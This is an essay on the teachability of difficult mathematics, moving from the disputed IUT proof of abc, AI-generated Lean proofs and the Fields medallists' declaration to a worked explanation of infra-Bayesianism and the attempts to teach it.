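In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with no common factor, where *a* + *b* = *c*, and the product *d* of the different primes that divide any of them. It is unusual for *d* to be smaller than *c*, as it is for 1 + 8 = 9, where the primes are 2 and 3 and *d* is 6. The conjecture is that, for any exponent greater than 1, *c* exceeds *d* raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. Mochizuki's approach, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), has a vocabulary that specialists in neighbouring areas did not know.

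That November O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that explaining it is the claimant's job. This seems too strict about who does the explaining, since Perelman left most of it to other people. But somebody has to succeed at it, and attempts to explain IUT kept failing. In 2015 many arithmetic geometers with no earlier exposure to the theory gathered at Oxford to study it. Kiran Kedlaya, in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), recalls the workshop as enlightening but says it brought no breakthrough in the community's understanding. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days talking with Mochizuki in Kyoto and came back with the specific objection that they saw no valid argument for Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, on which the abc proof depends. A Kyoto journal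 still published the papers in 2021.

The most thorough attempt to teach IUT to outsiders began in 2024. Project LANA, run from ZEN University in Japan, set out to translate the theory into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its core members include Kedlaya and two mathematicians who had led the formalization of a theorem of Scholze's. Another core member, Yuichiro Hoshi from Mochizuki's institute, did the teaching. They held intensive meetings in four countries. By March 2026 they understood much of the theory well but were stuck on the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Hoshi said that many members felt an insurmountable wall there, and he partly blamed his own explanations. Another member, Adam Topaz, could not yet say whether the proof had a gap or they had failed to understand it.

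In July the team released Project LANA's *Interim Report on IUT Theory* (2026). Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, read it as confirming Scholze and Stix, because Mochizuki treats two different things as the same and LANA found no argument that they are. A commenter there quoted passages from it that complicate this reading. Scholze and Stix had followed a chain of identifications between several copies of the real number line and found that following it back to its start changes the scale. Correcting for the change makes the final inequality too weak to prove abc. LANA agrees about the chain but thinks Mochizuki intended to make the comparison elsewhere and doesn't need the chain. His argument then needs a different compatibility statement, which the team calls "not manifestly false" and cannot prove. Woit, who describes his opinion as a non-expert's, replied that the gap is in the same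 place.

Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki never properly proved the existence of many structures that the argument has to compare, and that Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that such structures cannot exist. Mochizuki has not conceded. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) describes his own Lean project, whose collaborators include Hoshi, and presents formalization as a tool for communication as well as verification.

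The published proof has a gap that no one has filled to the satisfaction of the people who tried hardest to learn it. Their failure is much stronger evidence than the disappointment at Oxford, because they had more time, a patient teacher from inside the theory's circle and no obvious wish to see it fail. Kedlaya had even offered to use "social capital" to promote a positive verdict. Their failure doesn't show that IUT is empty, but outsiders now have a precise statement that somebody must prove, which is much more useful than hearing that the papers are hard.

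Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and a list of other famous problems in number theory, working "heavily heavily" with the company's model Claude. Melissa Tart noted that the proofs were still unpublished a day later, so nobody else could yet study them. If correct, the abc proof, which takes a different route from Mochizuki's, would show that the conjecture is true but not whether his step is valid. A theory can therefore aim at a true conclusion without helping to establish it.

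### Proofs without a person to explain them

Perelman's readers had to understand his proof to check it, but a computer can now check a proof without anyone having to understand it. On 6 December 2026, Bhatt and Kollár posted about 4.5 million lines of Lean code from someone who wished to remain anonymous (*Resolutions*, 2026). The code proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. A singularity is a point where a shape defined by polynomial equations crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip, and resolving it means finding a smooth shape that matches the original everywhere else. Heisuke Hironaka showed in 1964 that this is always possible over familiar number systems such as the rationals. In positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0, the general problem had remained open.

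The code took several days to compile. Bhatt and Kollár added some expositions that a language model wrote from the code, but they do not guarantee that these are correct or match the code, and they claim no mathematical contribution of their own. The theorem therefore came before any explanation that a named person would vouch for. Size alone doesn't cause this. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean in its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians had studied and taught a human proof of that theorem for decades.

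In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Scholze and Terence Tao, objected to the way AI companies use such problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can solve major open problems but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. They fear that a stream of hastily announced solutions will leave no time to isolate the ideas, and that this process will break down.

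In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics is in understanding, but replies that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already exceeded what any one mathematician could absorb, and it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, instead places the value of mathematics in its consistency and its reliability in support of science.

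Someone who only needs to know whether singularities can be resolved benefits from a proof even if nobody understands it yet, so a result doesn't have to be teachable to be progress on a clearly stated question. The medallists' point still matters for judging theories, because outsiders have long taken a solution to a hard problem as evidence that somebody had an idea others could learn. This evidence is much weaker now that people are not the only ones solving hard problems, so anyone who wants to know whether there is a learnable idea has to look for it separately.

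STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper submitted for 2027. The committee explains in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Submissions carry their authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides, but a listed author must appear in the video and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits. STOC lists 1,665 submissions. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, after about 800 in each of the two previous years.

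The argument from teachability is about what a stranger can learn, but the video tests the author. An author who explains a proof well has shown some understanding of it, yet the reviewers may still be unable to use the method. The videos also stay private, so people outside the committee can't judge the results. A rehearsed talk mostly shows that the author can restate the proof. Questions from the audience would reveal more, which is perhaps why the committee worries so much about speakers who can't answer them at the conference.

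### When the definitions are in doubt

In all these mathematical cases, everybody agreed on what the continuum hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture and abc meant, and disagreed at most about whether someone had a proof. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, shows why this agreement matters. He gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This is false, because natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, so a person has to notice that it isn't the theorem Fermat had in mind.

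Checking the definitions becomes laborious with larger theorems. The company Axiom's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for the classification, because mathematicians already knew what the answer should be, and a badly defined group would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

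Alignment theorists have far fewer ways to check their work. A proof checker cannot detect that a definition of an agent omits what makes real agents dangerous, and there is no older, agreed statement about agents to compare the definition with, whereas there was one for Fermat's Last Theorem. When LANA was announced, Topaz said that only human mathematicians can judge whether the definitions and statements are the right ones. Alpöge's experience with Claude suggests how much can depend on finding the right definition. According to 鹭羽 (2026), in *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*, Alpöge said that they had been searching for a "missing definition" and that, once they had it, they solved the number-theory problems one after another. They could tell that it was the right definition because it let them solve problems other people had set.

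A newcomer can help check a definition by trying it on cases people already have firm opinions about. If a proposed definition of agency implies that a falling rock is pursuing a goal, or that a chess champion isn't, a student working through exercises may notice this before anyone has used the definition to prove a theorem. Such exercises test the definition as well as the student's understanding of it, as long as the examples come from outside the theory.

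## Infra-Bayesianism explained through one guarantee

A guessing game illustrates infra-Bayesianism. An agent watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each bit before it appears. Each wrong guess adds 1 to the agent's loss, and a right guess adds nothing. The usual theory of learning allows an otherwise excellent agent to be wrong every time in this game, while infra-Bayesianism limits how badly the agent can do. The example comes from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) by David Matolcsi, who studied the theory on a research scholarship.

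### Learning when the truth is on the list

In learning theory, an environment gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history, and a policy tells the agent what to do after any history. The agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible. It will suffer losses *ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂, *ℓ*₃ and so on for as long as it lives, and theorists combine them into a weighted average:

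*L* = (1 − *γ*)(*ℓ*₁ + *γℓ*₂ + *γ*²*ℓ*₃ + …).

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. At *γ* = 0.999 the agent cares mostly about the next few thousand turns, and as *γ* approaches 1 it can afford to explore for longer. Let *L*(*π*, *e*) be the average loss that policy *π* can expect in environment *e*. The regret of *π* in *e* is how much worse it does than the best policy for that environment:

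regret(*π*, *e*) = *L*(*π*, *e*) − min *L*(*π*′, *e*), with the minimum over all policies *π*′.

A class is learnable if there are policies, one for each *γ*, whose regret approaches 0 in every environment in the class as *γ* approaches 1. Some classes aren't learnable. Suppose the first turn offers two buttons, and in one environment the left button brings permanent bliss and the right one permanent misery, while in another environment the effects are swapped. No policy has low regret in both. According to Matolcsi, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of such traps, though the real world is full of them. The guessing game avoids the problem because the bits don't depend on the guesses.

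### An agent that is always wrong

Let the hypothesis class be all finite-state machines. Each machine moves between finitely many internal states, possibly at random, and outputs a bit at each step. These machines can simulate any biased coin or repeating pattern, and an agent can learn the whole class.

Now suppose the actual sequence has a 1 in every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. It begins 1110111001101110. Every fourth bit is 0, because 4 divides its position.

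No finite-state machine can produce this sequence forever, because its output would eventually repeat with some period *p*. Let *n* be a square-free number from the repeating part and *q* a prime that doesn't divide *p*. One of the numbers *n*, *n* + *p*, *n* + 2*p* and so on is a multiple of *q*², so the sequence has a 0 at that position, but the repetition requires a 1. The agent's hypothesis class therefore doesn't contain the true environment, which makes this a case of non-realizability.

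Any policy that learns the class can be altered so that, as long as the history matches the square-free sequence, it guesses 0 in the square-free positions and 1 in the others. This exception hardly matters in any environment the agent considers possible. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, for example, the history continues to match with probability at most 0.6 each turn, so the exception applies for at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 turns on average. The fraction of turns affected goes to zero as the agent's lifetime grows, so the altered policy still learns the whole class. But on the square-free sequence it guesses every bit wrong, including every fourth bit.

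Matolcsi concedes that the exception is contrived, since nobody would build such an agent on purpose, but argues that low regret on the class doesn't rule it out. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives a less artificial example of failure. An agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after *h* heads in *n* flips it should give the next head a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The flips actually come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips, the agent has seen five heads and gives another head a probability of 6/9, just before a run of eight tails. It makes the same mistake at the end of every block, however much data it has.

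A Bayesian with a better prior might avoid this problem. Matolcsi cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable pattern and favours simple ones. The theorem shows that if every second bit is 0, Solomonoff induction learns to predict those zeros, whatever the other bits are. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody knew whether it also learns the pattern if those bits are 0 only 80% of the time. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, though, so the theorem doesn't help an agent that has to fit inside the world.

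For such an agent, non-realizability seems hard to avoid. Kosoy told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent which reflects on itself cannot have a perfect model of itself, because it could look up what the model predicted it would do and then do the opposite. A commenter under Gelb's post objected that learning about a process doesn't always require simulating it. Suppose a machine takes in a network and reports either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group without any connections. Both are hard to compute, but one can tell which the machine reports by giving it a fully connected network of 50 points, because the answer will be 50 or 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a class which people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn is extremely unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That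 seems right about the universe, but the objection shows that a hypothesis can be easy to recognize even when it is hard to compute.

### Betting on a set of probabilities

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, *p*, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. An even bet of 1 on heads has an expected value of 2*p* − 1, which is lowest at *p* = 0.4, where it is −0.2. The same bet on tails has an expected value of 1 − 2*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it is −0.4. Declining to bet is worth 0 in every case, so the agent takes neither side. A Bayesian would have to choose a single probability, and would bet on heads if that probability were 0.55.

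People often behave like the first agent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the Ellsberg paradox, an experiment with two urns. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has 100 balls in unknown proportions. People typically offer less for a ticket that pays $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red than for the same ticket on the known urn, and they offer equally little for a ticket on black. A Bayesian cannot do this, because the two tickets on the unknown urn together pay exactly $100, so their values must add up to $100. If the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case rule values each of its tickets at $40.

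This kind of caution helps when someone else can predict the agent. In Gelb's example, a powerful predictor, Omega, has two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks only one of them. A player who accepts the bet wins 1.1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answers don't influence the truth and regards the bet as favourable. But Omega foresees both his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so his expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose the question, finds that betting has a negative worst-case value, and declines. A Bayesian who was suspicious of Omega could also decline, but Gelb argues that this would require an odd view of how answers and questions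 cause each other.

### The game against Murphy

The worst case is easier to picture as an imaginary opponent, Murphy, who knows the agent's whole policy and tries to make it lose as much as possible. Murphy has to obey a law that the agent doesn't know at the start, and the agent's hypotheses are now guesses about this law. After each history, a law gives a set of probability distributions, and Murphy may pick any of them for the next observation. An ordinary environment is a law in which each set contains only one distribution, so Murphy has no choice. Matolcsi later used the same game to answer a bounty for an explanation of the theory.

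The definitions carry over, except that the loss *L*(*π*, *Λ*) of a policy under a law *Λ* is now the largest loss that Murphy can inflict on it without breaking the law. Regret is the difference between this loss and the lowest loss any policy can achieve under *Λ*. Kosoy points out that this has the mathematical structure of a two-player zero-sum game, but that nobody has to believe the opponent exists, because it represents caution about whatever the agent cannot quantify.

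Kosoy illustrates a useful law with the traffic lights of a small city. The residents of one district make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but how they split those trips between the beach and the cinema depends unpredictably on factors such as the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The law fixes the average total and lets Murphy choose the split. An agent that learns the total can set the lights well for the worst split without forecasting how popular a film will be.

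The sets in a law are convex, so they include every mixture of their members. Suppose Murphy may use a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads or one with a 0.7 chance. The expected loss of any fixed action changes linearly with the chance of heads, so it is greatest at either 0.4 or 0.7. Adding all the coins in between doesn't change the worst case, and Murphy could already imitate them by choosing between the two coins at random. The sets also include their boundaries, because otherwise there might be no worst member, only a series of ever worse ones.

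Murphy can behave well for years to mislead the agent, so it isn't obvious that an agent could learn the law. Matolcsi gives a short argument that it can when the law allows Murphy the same choices on every turn and they depend only on the agent's current action. The agent mostly plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and occasionally tries the others, less and less often. Let *a* be the best action under the true law, with a worst-case loss of *c*. In the long run, the average loss from *a* is about *c* or less, whatever Murphy does. The agent plays another action regularly only while that action's average loss is no higher than that of *a*, so if Murphy makes an action look good and then exploits it, the agent stops playing it regularly. The agent's overall average loss therefore ends up at *c* or below. Kosoy proved a more general result for laws with a finite number of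 hidden states, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

### At least a quarter of the bits

Consider the law that every fourth bit is 0, with Murphy free to choose the rest. A machine with four states can keep count of the positions, so the law belongs to a modest class that an agent can learn. Suppose the agent's policy has low regret under every law in this class. Whenever every fourth bit is in fact 0, such an agent will get at least a quarter of the bits right in the long run, and the proof is by contradiction:

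1. Under this law, the best policy gets exactly a quarter right. It guesses 0 on every fourth bit and is correct there. On every other turn Murphy foresees the guess and shows the opposite.
2. Suppose that on some sequence in which every fourth bit is 0, the agent's share of right guesses stays below a quarter by some fixed amount, say 5 percentage points, however close *γ* is to 1.
3. That sequence obeys the law, so Murphy may play it. The agent's regret under the law is then at least 0.05.
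4. But the agent's regret under every law in its class approaches 0, which contradicts step 3.

The agent that was always wrong is therefore impossible here. The proof doesn't use square-free numbers, and the remaining three-quarters of the bits could come from a process that no computer can reproduce. The agent only needs its class to contain a true partial description. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, state the general result that an agent with low regret on every model in its class will earn, on average, at least roughly what the most favourable true model guarantees.

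A richer class can thus give a better guarantee. Bits in positions divisible by 9 are also 0 in the square-free sequence, and a law that covers multiples of 4 and multiples of 9 fixes 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of all bits. The last column of the table gives the guarantee if the agent could toss a coin whose result Murphy cannot foresee, and so also be right on half of the bits the law leaves free.

| Positions in which the law requires a 0 | Guaranteed share right if Murphy foresees every guess | Guaranteed share right with a private coin |
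|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Multiples of 4, 9 or 25 | 36% | 68% |
| Limit, as the law covers more squares of primes | 39.2% | 69.6% |

### What the guarantee permits

An agent that keeps guessing 1 on the square-free sequence gets every fourth bit wrong, even though that bit is always 0. It is still right about 61% of the time, because the proportion of square-free numbers is 6/*π*² ≈ 0.608. This is higher than every figure in the middle column, so the guarantee allows it. A Murphy with enough freedom to produce the square-free sequence could have made this agent lose far more often by showing 0s, so the agent's poor performance on this sequence doesn't add to its regret.

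Kosoy doesn't regard this as a defect. She cares about how well the agent does overall, and about getting particular bits right only as a means to that. She also argues that in a world that can react to the agent, a wrong guess on a fourth bit might make other bits easier to guess, so an agent that allows for this possibility cannot treat such a guess as an obvious mistake. This is a fair point about the real world, but it doesn't apply to the simple game, where the guesses have no effect.

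If the agent had a private coin, it could not just keep guessing 1, because 61% is below the 62.5% in the first row of the table. The result is therefore weak partly because Murphy can foresee everything. Kosoy gives a reason for allowing this in a comment under Matolcsi's post. If some randomness were always hidden from Murphy, the theory could no longer represent Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty depending on what it expects the agent to do. She adds that a more complicated mechanism might let the theory represent some versions of the problem.

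Matolcsi also tests the guarantee on plainly pointless behaviour. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for every 1 in the sequence, whatever it does, and can press a button that only loses it another point. One policy is to press the button for as long as the square-free sequence continues. On that sequence, the policy loses 10 × 0.608 + 1 = 7.08 points per turn. If the agent's best law specifies only that every fourth bit is 0, Murphy could have made it lose 7.5 points per turn by making all the other bits 1. Murphy gains nothing by tricking the agent into pressing the button, so the policy's regret stays low and the guarantee permits it. If the class also contains the law about multiples of 4 and 9, a sensible agent loses at most 6.67 points per turn under that law. Murphy can now make the agent lose more by tricking it into pressing the button, so the policy has a regret of at least 0.41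 and the guarantee excludes it. Whether the agent avoids an obvious mistake can therefore depend on how much of the rest of the world its laws describe.

Matolcsi makes the same point with a hot stove. If an agent has learned that the stove burns its hand, but then has more good luck than any of its laws can explain, the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove. Adding laws that limit the agent's average loss from the rest of the world doesn't reliably fix this. A law with a fixed averaging period fails if luck comes in longer and longer runs, and one that averages over the agent's whole life has to refer to *γ*, which the definition of learnability forbids.

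Kosoy replied that an agent which touches the stove is exploring. Chemists who mixed substances must once have looked as foolish, and touching the stove might always have some benefit that the agent hasn't discovered. Matolcsi answered that this doesn't explain why fine weather should remove the guarantee. Kosoy looked for a stricter requirement that would rule out such behaviour, but withdrew her first version because two laws can both be true and still have no best policy in common. Her point about exploration explains why a learning agent has to take some apparently foolish risks, but Matolcsi's objection about the weather seems to stand.

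### Why the agent must remember what it could have won

So far the agent has chosen a complete policy at the start and followed it. A real agent would rather update its beliefs as it goes. If it does this in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set, it can end up abandoning a good plan.

Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent guesses red or black and wins 1 if the guess is right. In one version of the game a yellow ball also wins 1, and in the other it wins nothing.

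If yellow wins, the agent should plan to guess black. It then wins on every black or yellow ball, a chance of exactly 2/3, while guessing red might win only 1/3 of the time. But if the agent hears "not yellow", it may abandon this plan when it updates each distribution separately. If the 60 balls are all black, the chance of red is now 1/3, and if they are nearly all yellow, the chance of black is close to 0. Guessing red now looks safer in the worst case, so the agent switches to red, even though it could have foreseen the switch from the start. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. If yellow wins nothing, guessing red is the right plan from the start.

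In 1993 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defined a different rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability. In the urn game this leaves the case where all 60 balls are black, so the agent guesses black in both versions.

| | Yellow wins 1 | Yellow wins nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan in advance | Black | Red |
| Update each distribution separately | Red | Red |
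| Keep only the likeliest distributions | Black | Black |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Black | Red |

No rule that ignores the payoff on yellow can be right in both columns, because the agent receives the same information in each. The infra-Bayesian update therefore records what the agent would have won in the cases that the observation rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how it works. In place of a probability distribution *μ*, the agent stores an affine measure, or a-measure, which consists of *μ*, a scale factor *λ* and an offset *b*. It values a payoff *f* at

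*λ*E*μ*[*f*] + *b*,

where E*μ* is the average under *μ*. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of the measure that agrees with it, without scaling that part back up to a total of 1. It then adds the expected payoff from the excluded part to *b*.

In the version where yellow wins 1, the two extreme urns are the one with no yellow balls and the one with no black balls. With no yellow balls, the offset is 0, and black is worth 2/3 and red 1/3. With no black balls, the offset is 2/3, which makes black worth 0 + 2/3 and red 1/3 + 2/3. The worst-case values are 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. In general a final step rescales the results, but here it changes nothing. With a single distribution in the set, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. The drawback is that the agent can no longer work out what to believe without considering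 what it wants, because its new beliefs depend on payoffs in a world it now knows isn't the real one.

### What the simple version leaves out

The full theory uses sets of a-measures from the start, which can express laws that sets of distributions cannot easily capture. Newcomb's problem is the usual example. To learn that a predictor is reliable, the agent needs a law that makes wrong predictions bad for Murphy. Under one proposal, all of the agent's losses vanish if it takes only the predictor's box and finds it empty. Murphy, who tries to maximize those losses, will then make sure the box is full.

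Aryal and colleagues programmed an agent for a version of the problem in which an open box always contains 1, and a closed box contains 10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the open one. With a predictor of accuracy *α*, taking only the closed box earns 10*α* on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10*α*. Taking only the closed box is better if *α* is above 0.55, and this is what their agent did. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

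Their other experiments give an idea of the downside of pessimism. An agent chose repeatedly between two options, one of which gave a reward more often but, in risky worlds, also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1% were had a median total regret of about 610 in the risky worlds, compared with 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian with the correct prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6 and that of a Bayesian with the correct prior was 0.4. Worst-case reasoning therefore protected against a badly wrong prior, but it led to much more regret than a correct prior when risky worlds were rare.

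The guarantee about the bits also doesn't limit computation time. A low-regret policy may exist, but the agent may need far too long to calculate its next move. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one case. The agent picks an option in each round, and linear equations relate that option to the average outcomes that Murphy may choose, as in the traffic example. Over *T* rounds, total regret grows roughly like the square root of *T*, so regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better. The paper also proves that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so they have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP. Its setting has the same constraints in every round, so it doesn't directly cover even the law that every fourth bit is 0.

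## What the attempts to teach infra-Bayesianism showed

David Matolcsi published the guessing game with the square-free sequence in 2023, more than two years after Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism. Several people had already tried to explain the theory, and others have tried since. Most of them posted their work on forums where readers could reply, so outsiders can see what the explainers could do with the theory and what their readers could do afterwards.

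### Explainers who got further than their readers

The 2020 sequence taught few people without extra help, and its authors no longer recommend it to beginners. While Adam Shimi was writing his 2021 guide, Kosoy and Appel answered all his questions, and Appel gave him the geometrical picture he used for one of the main theorems. Shimi explained what problem the theory addresses and how its main objects fit together. He left out many of the proofs, partly because he wasn't sure he understood them all, and he admitted he didn't know exactly where one condition in the central definition mattered. His guide restates the theory well, but he had too much access to Kosoy and Appel to count as a newcomer.

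In *[Closed] Job Offering* (2022), Abram Demski advertised for somebody to explain infra-Bayesianism better. He thought the theory was very promising because it can limit how bad an agent's decisions are, whereas logical induction is better at limiting how bad its predictions are. But several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. Demski had co-written *Embedded Agency* and was probably better prepared than nearly all other readers. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, yet he still wasn't fluent enough to use the concepts in his own research.

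The comments under the advertisement show that even restating the theory was error-prone. One reader still couldn't say what an inframeasure was in words, and guessed that the point might be "to put some bayes in your bayes". Someone else gave a far better summary, saying that the theory uses something like sets of probability distributions, but with a good update rule, which earlier work on such sets had lacked. This commenter added that updating every distribution separately isn't enough, because of "reasons i am forgetting". Kosoy explained that an agent updating in this way may abandon a good plan, like the player in the urn game. She also pointed out that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper already contained an equivalent of the correct rule, and that the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by acting. The commenter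 had understood a good deal but had forgotten the argument for a central step, and an outsider who relied on the summary would have wrongly credited the theory with a discovery that economists had made.

Demski's plans for the new employee included a textbook and an exercise sheet. Somebody later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, and the answer was just "Yes".

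Some explainers did learn to use the update rule. Jan Kirchner applied it to someone looking for a phone in the dark, who has two rival guesses about where it is and then sees a red light blink. If the agent gets no payoff in the cases that the light rules out, the result looks much like Bayes' rule applied to each guess. When Kirchner set that payoff to 1, the guess that had predicted the light badly came out much stronger. He read this as extreme caution. The growth seems to come from the offset, which records payoffs in excluded cases and isn't a degree of belief, so his plots are easy to misread. Kirchner could calculate with the rule, but he admitted that he did not follow the motivation for tracking those payoffs, although he had read it at least twice.

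Kirchner's explainer left one reader "much more confused than I was before". The reader wanted to know what space the events belonged to and how the payoff function connected to the rest. Kirchner agreed that the post didn't make these things clear. He had cut the derivations because they would have required a lot of measure theory.

Thomas Larsen's explainer of May 2022 was more successful. One reader, whom the mathematics had previously kept away, found the theory's sets of distributions intuitive and compared them to probabilities given as intervals, adding "Not quite, of course". The comparison is a reasonable restatement of the simplest case. Another reader raised the good question of how the agent decides which environments to consider, since an agent that feared every possible environment would do crazy things. The answer is that the agent has to learn which laws Murphy obeys.

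A third reader, a newcomer, found a gap in the argument for why the theory is needed. Larsen had written that an agent cannot contain a model of a world that includes the agent, because this leads to infinite regress. The reader objected that a program can contain a compressed description of itself, and that programmers have written many programs that print their own text. The exchange left a narrower claim in place, that an agent smaller than half its environment cannot encode every possible state of the rest, though it may still be able to encode the likely ones. The correction does not affect the theorems.

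### A prize for a translation

John Wentworth suspected that infra-Bayesianism was ordinary game theory in unnecessarily abstract language. In the spring of 2023 he offered $500 for an explainer that translated it back into game theory. He wanted it to cover the main definitions and results, what they meant intuitively, and whether an existing theorem of game theory could do the same job. An explanation of where the translation failed could also win. Other people added $980, bringing the pool to $1,480.

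Wentworth included a three-paragraph sample of what he had in mind. It presents the theory as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary, and derives convexity from the adversary's freedom to choose at random. He entered the sample in his own contest and would not pay out a prize unless someone added something of value to it.

The sample was largely right. Kosoy had told Wentworth in person that the game-theoretic view basically worked, and Kosoy's 2024 thesis takes the same view. So an outsider had restated the core of the theory in another field's vocabulary before the contest produced anything. While the contest was still open, someone who had looked closely at the theory told Wentworth that it might not be very insightful. He kept the offer open but expected to be disappointed.

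No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked for. He paid 75% of the pool, or $1,110, to Matolcsi for *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023), which introduces Murphy and his laws without formulas. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction that used significantly different concepts and language from the original. It gave him a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does and doesn't do, and roughly why. He withheld the rest of the money because Matolcsi had not connected the ideas to the mathematics.

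The contest was an incomplete test of teaching. The sample recorded what Wentworth understood beforehand, so anyone can check what Matolcsi had to improve on. But the only evidence that Wentworth understood more afterwards is his own report, and people are poor judges of how much they understand. Three new paragraphs from him would have been much better evidence.

A reading group complained that the winning entry made no attempt to explain convexity, and Matolcsi replied by quoting the paragraph that explained it. But another reader identified a crux of the theory, even though the entry contained no mathematics. This reader asked whether Murphy is supposed to know how the agent generates its random guesses, and what could justify this. The assumption matters because an agent with a private coin would have a much stronger guarantee in the guessing game.

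Wentworth had asked for the major results, and Matolcsi answered that he really didn't know of many. His explanation of the theory was good enough to win the prize, but it left the prize's sponsor with less to be impressed by than the original posts had suggested.

### Three months with the theory

Matolcsi had given his reasons in a mostly critical review that February. He had a background in pure mathematics and had studied the theory for three months under Kosoy on SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in alignment. He wrote that he had still not come close to understanding the theory in detail. According to Kosoy, only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence. A commenter named Kosoy and Appel as two of them and asked who the third was.

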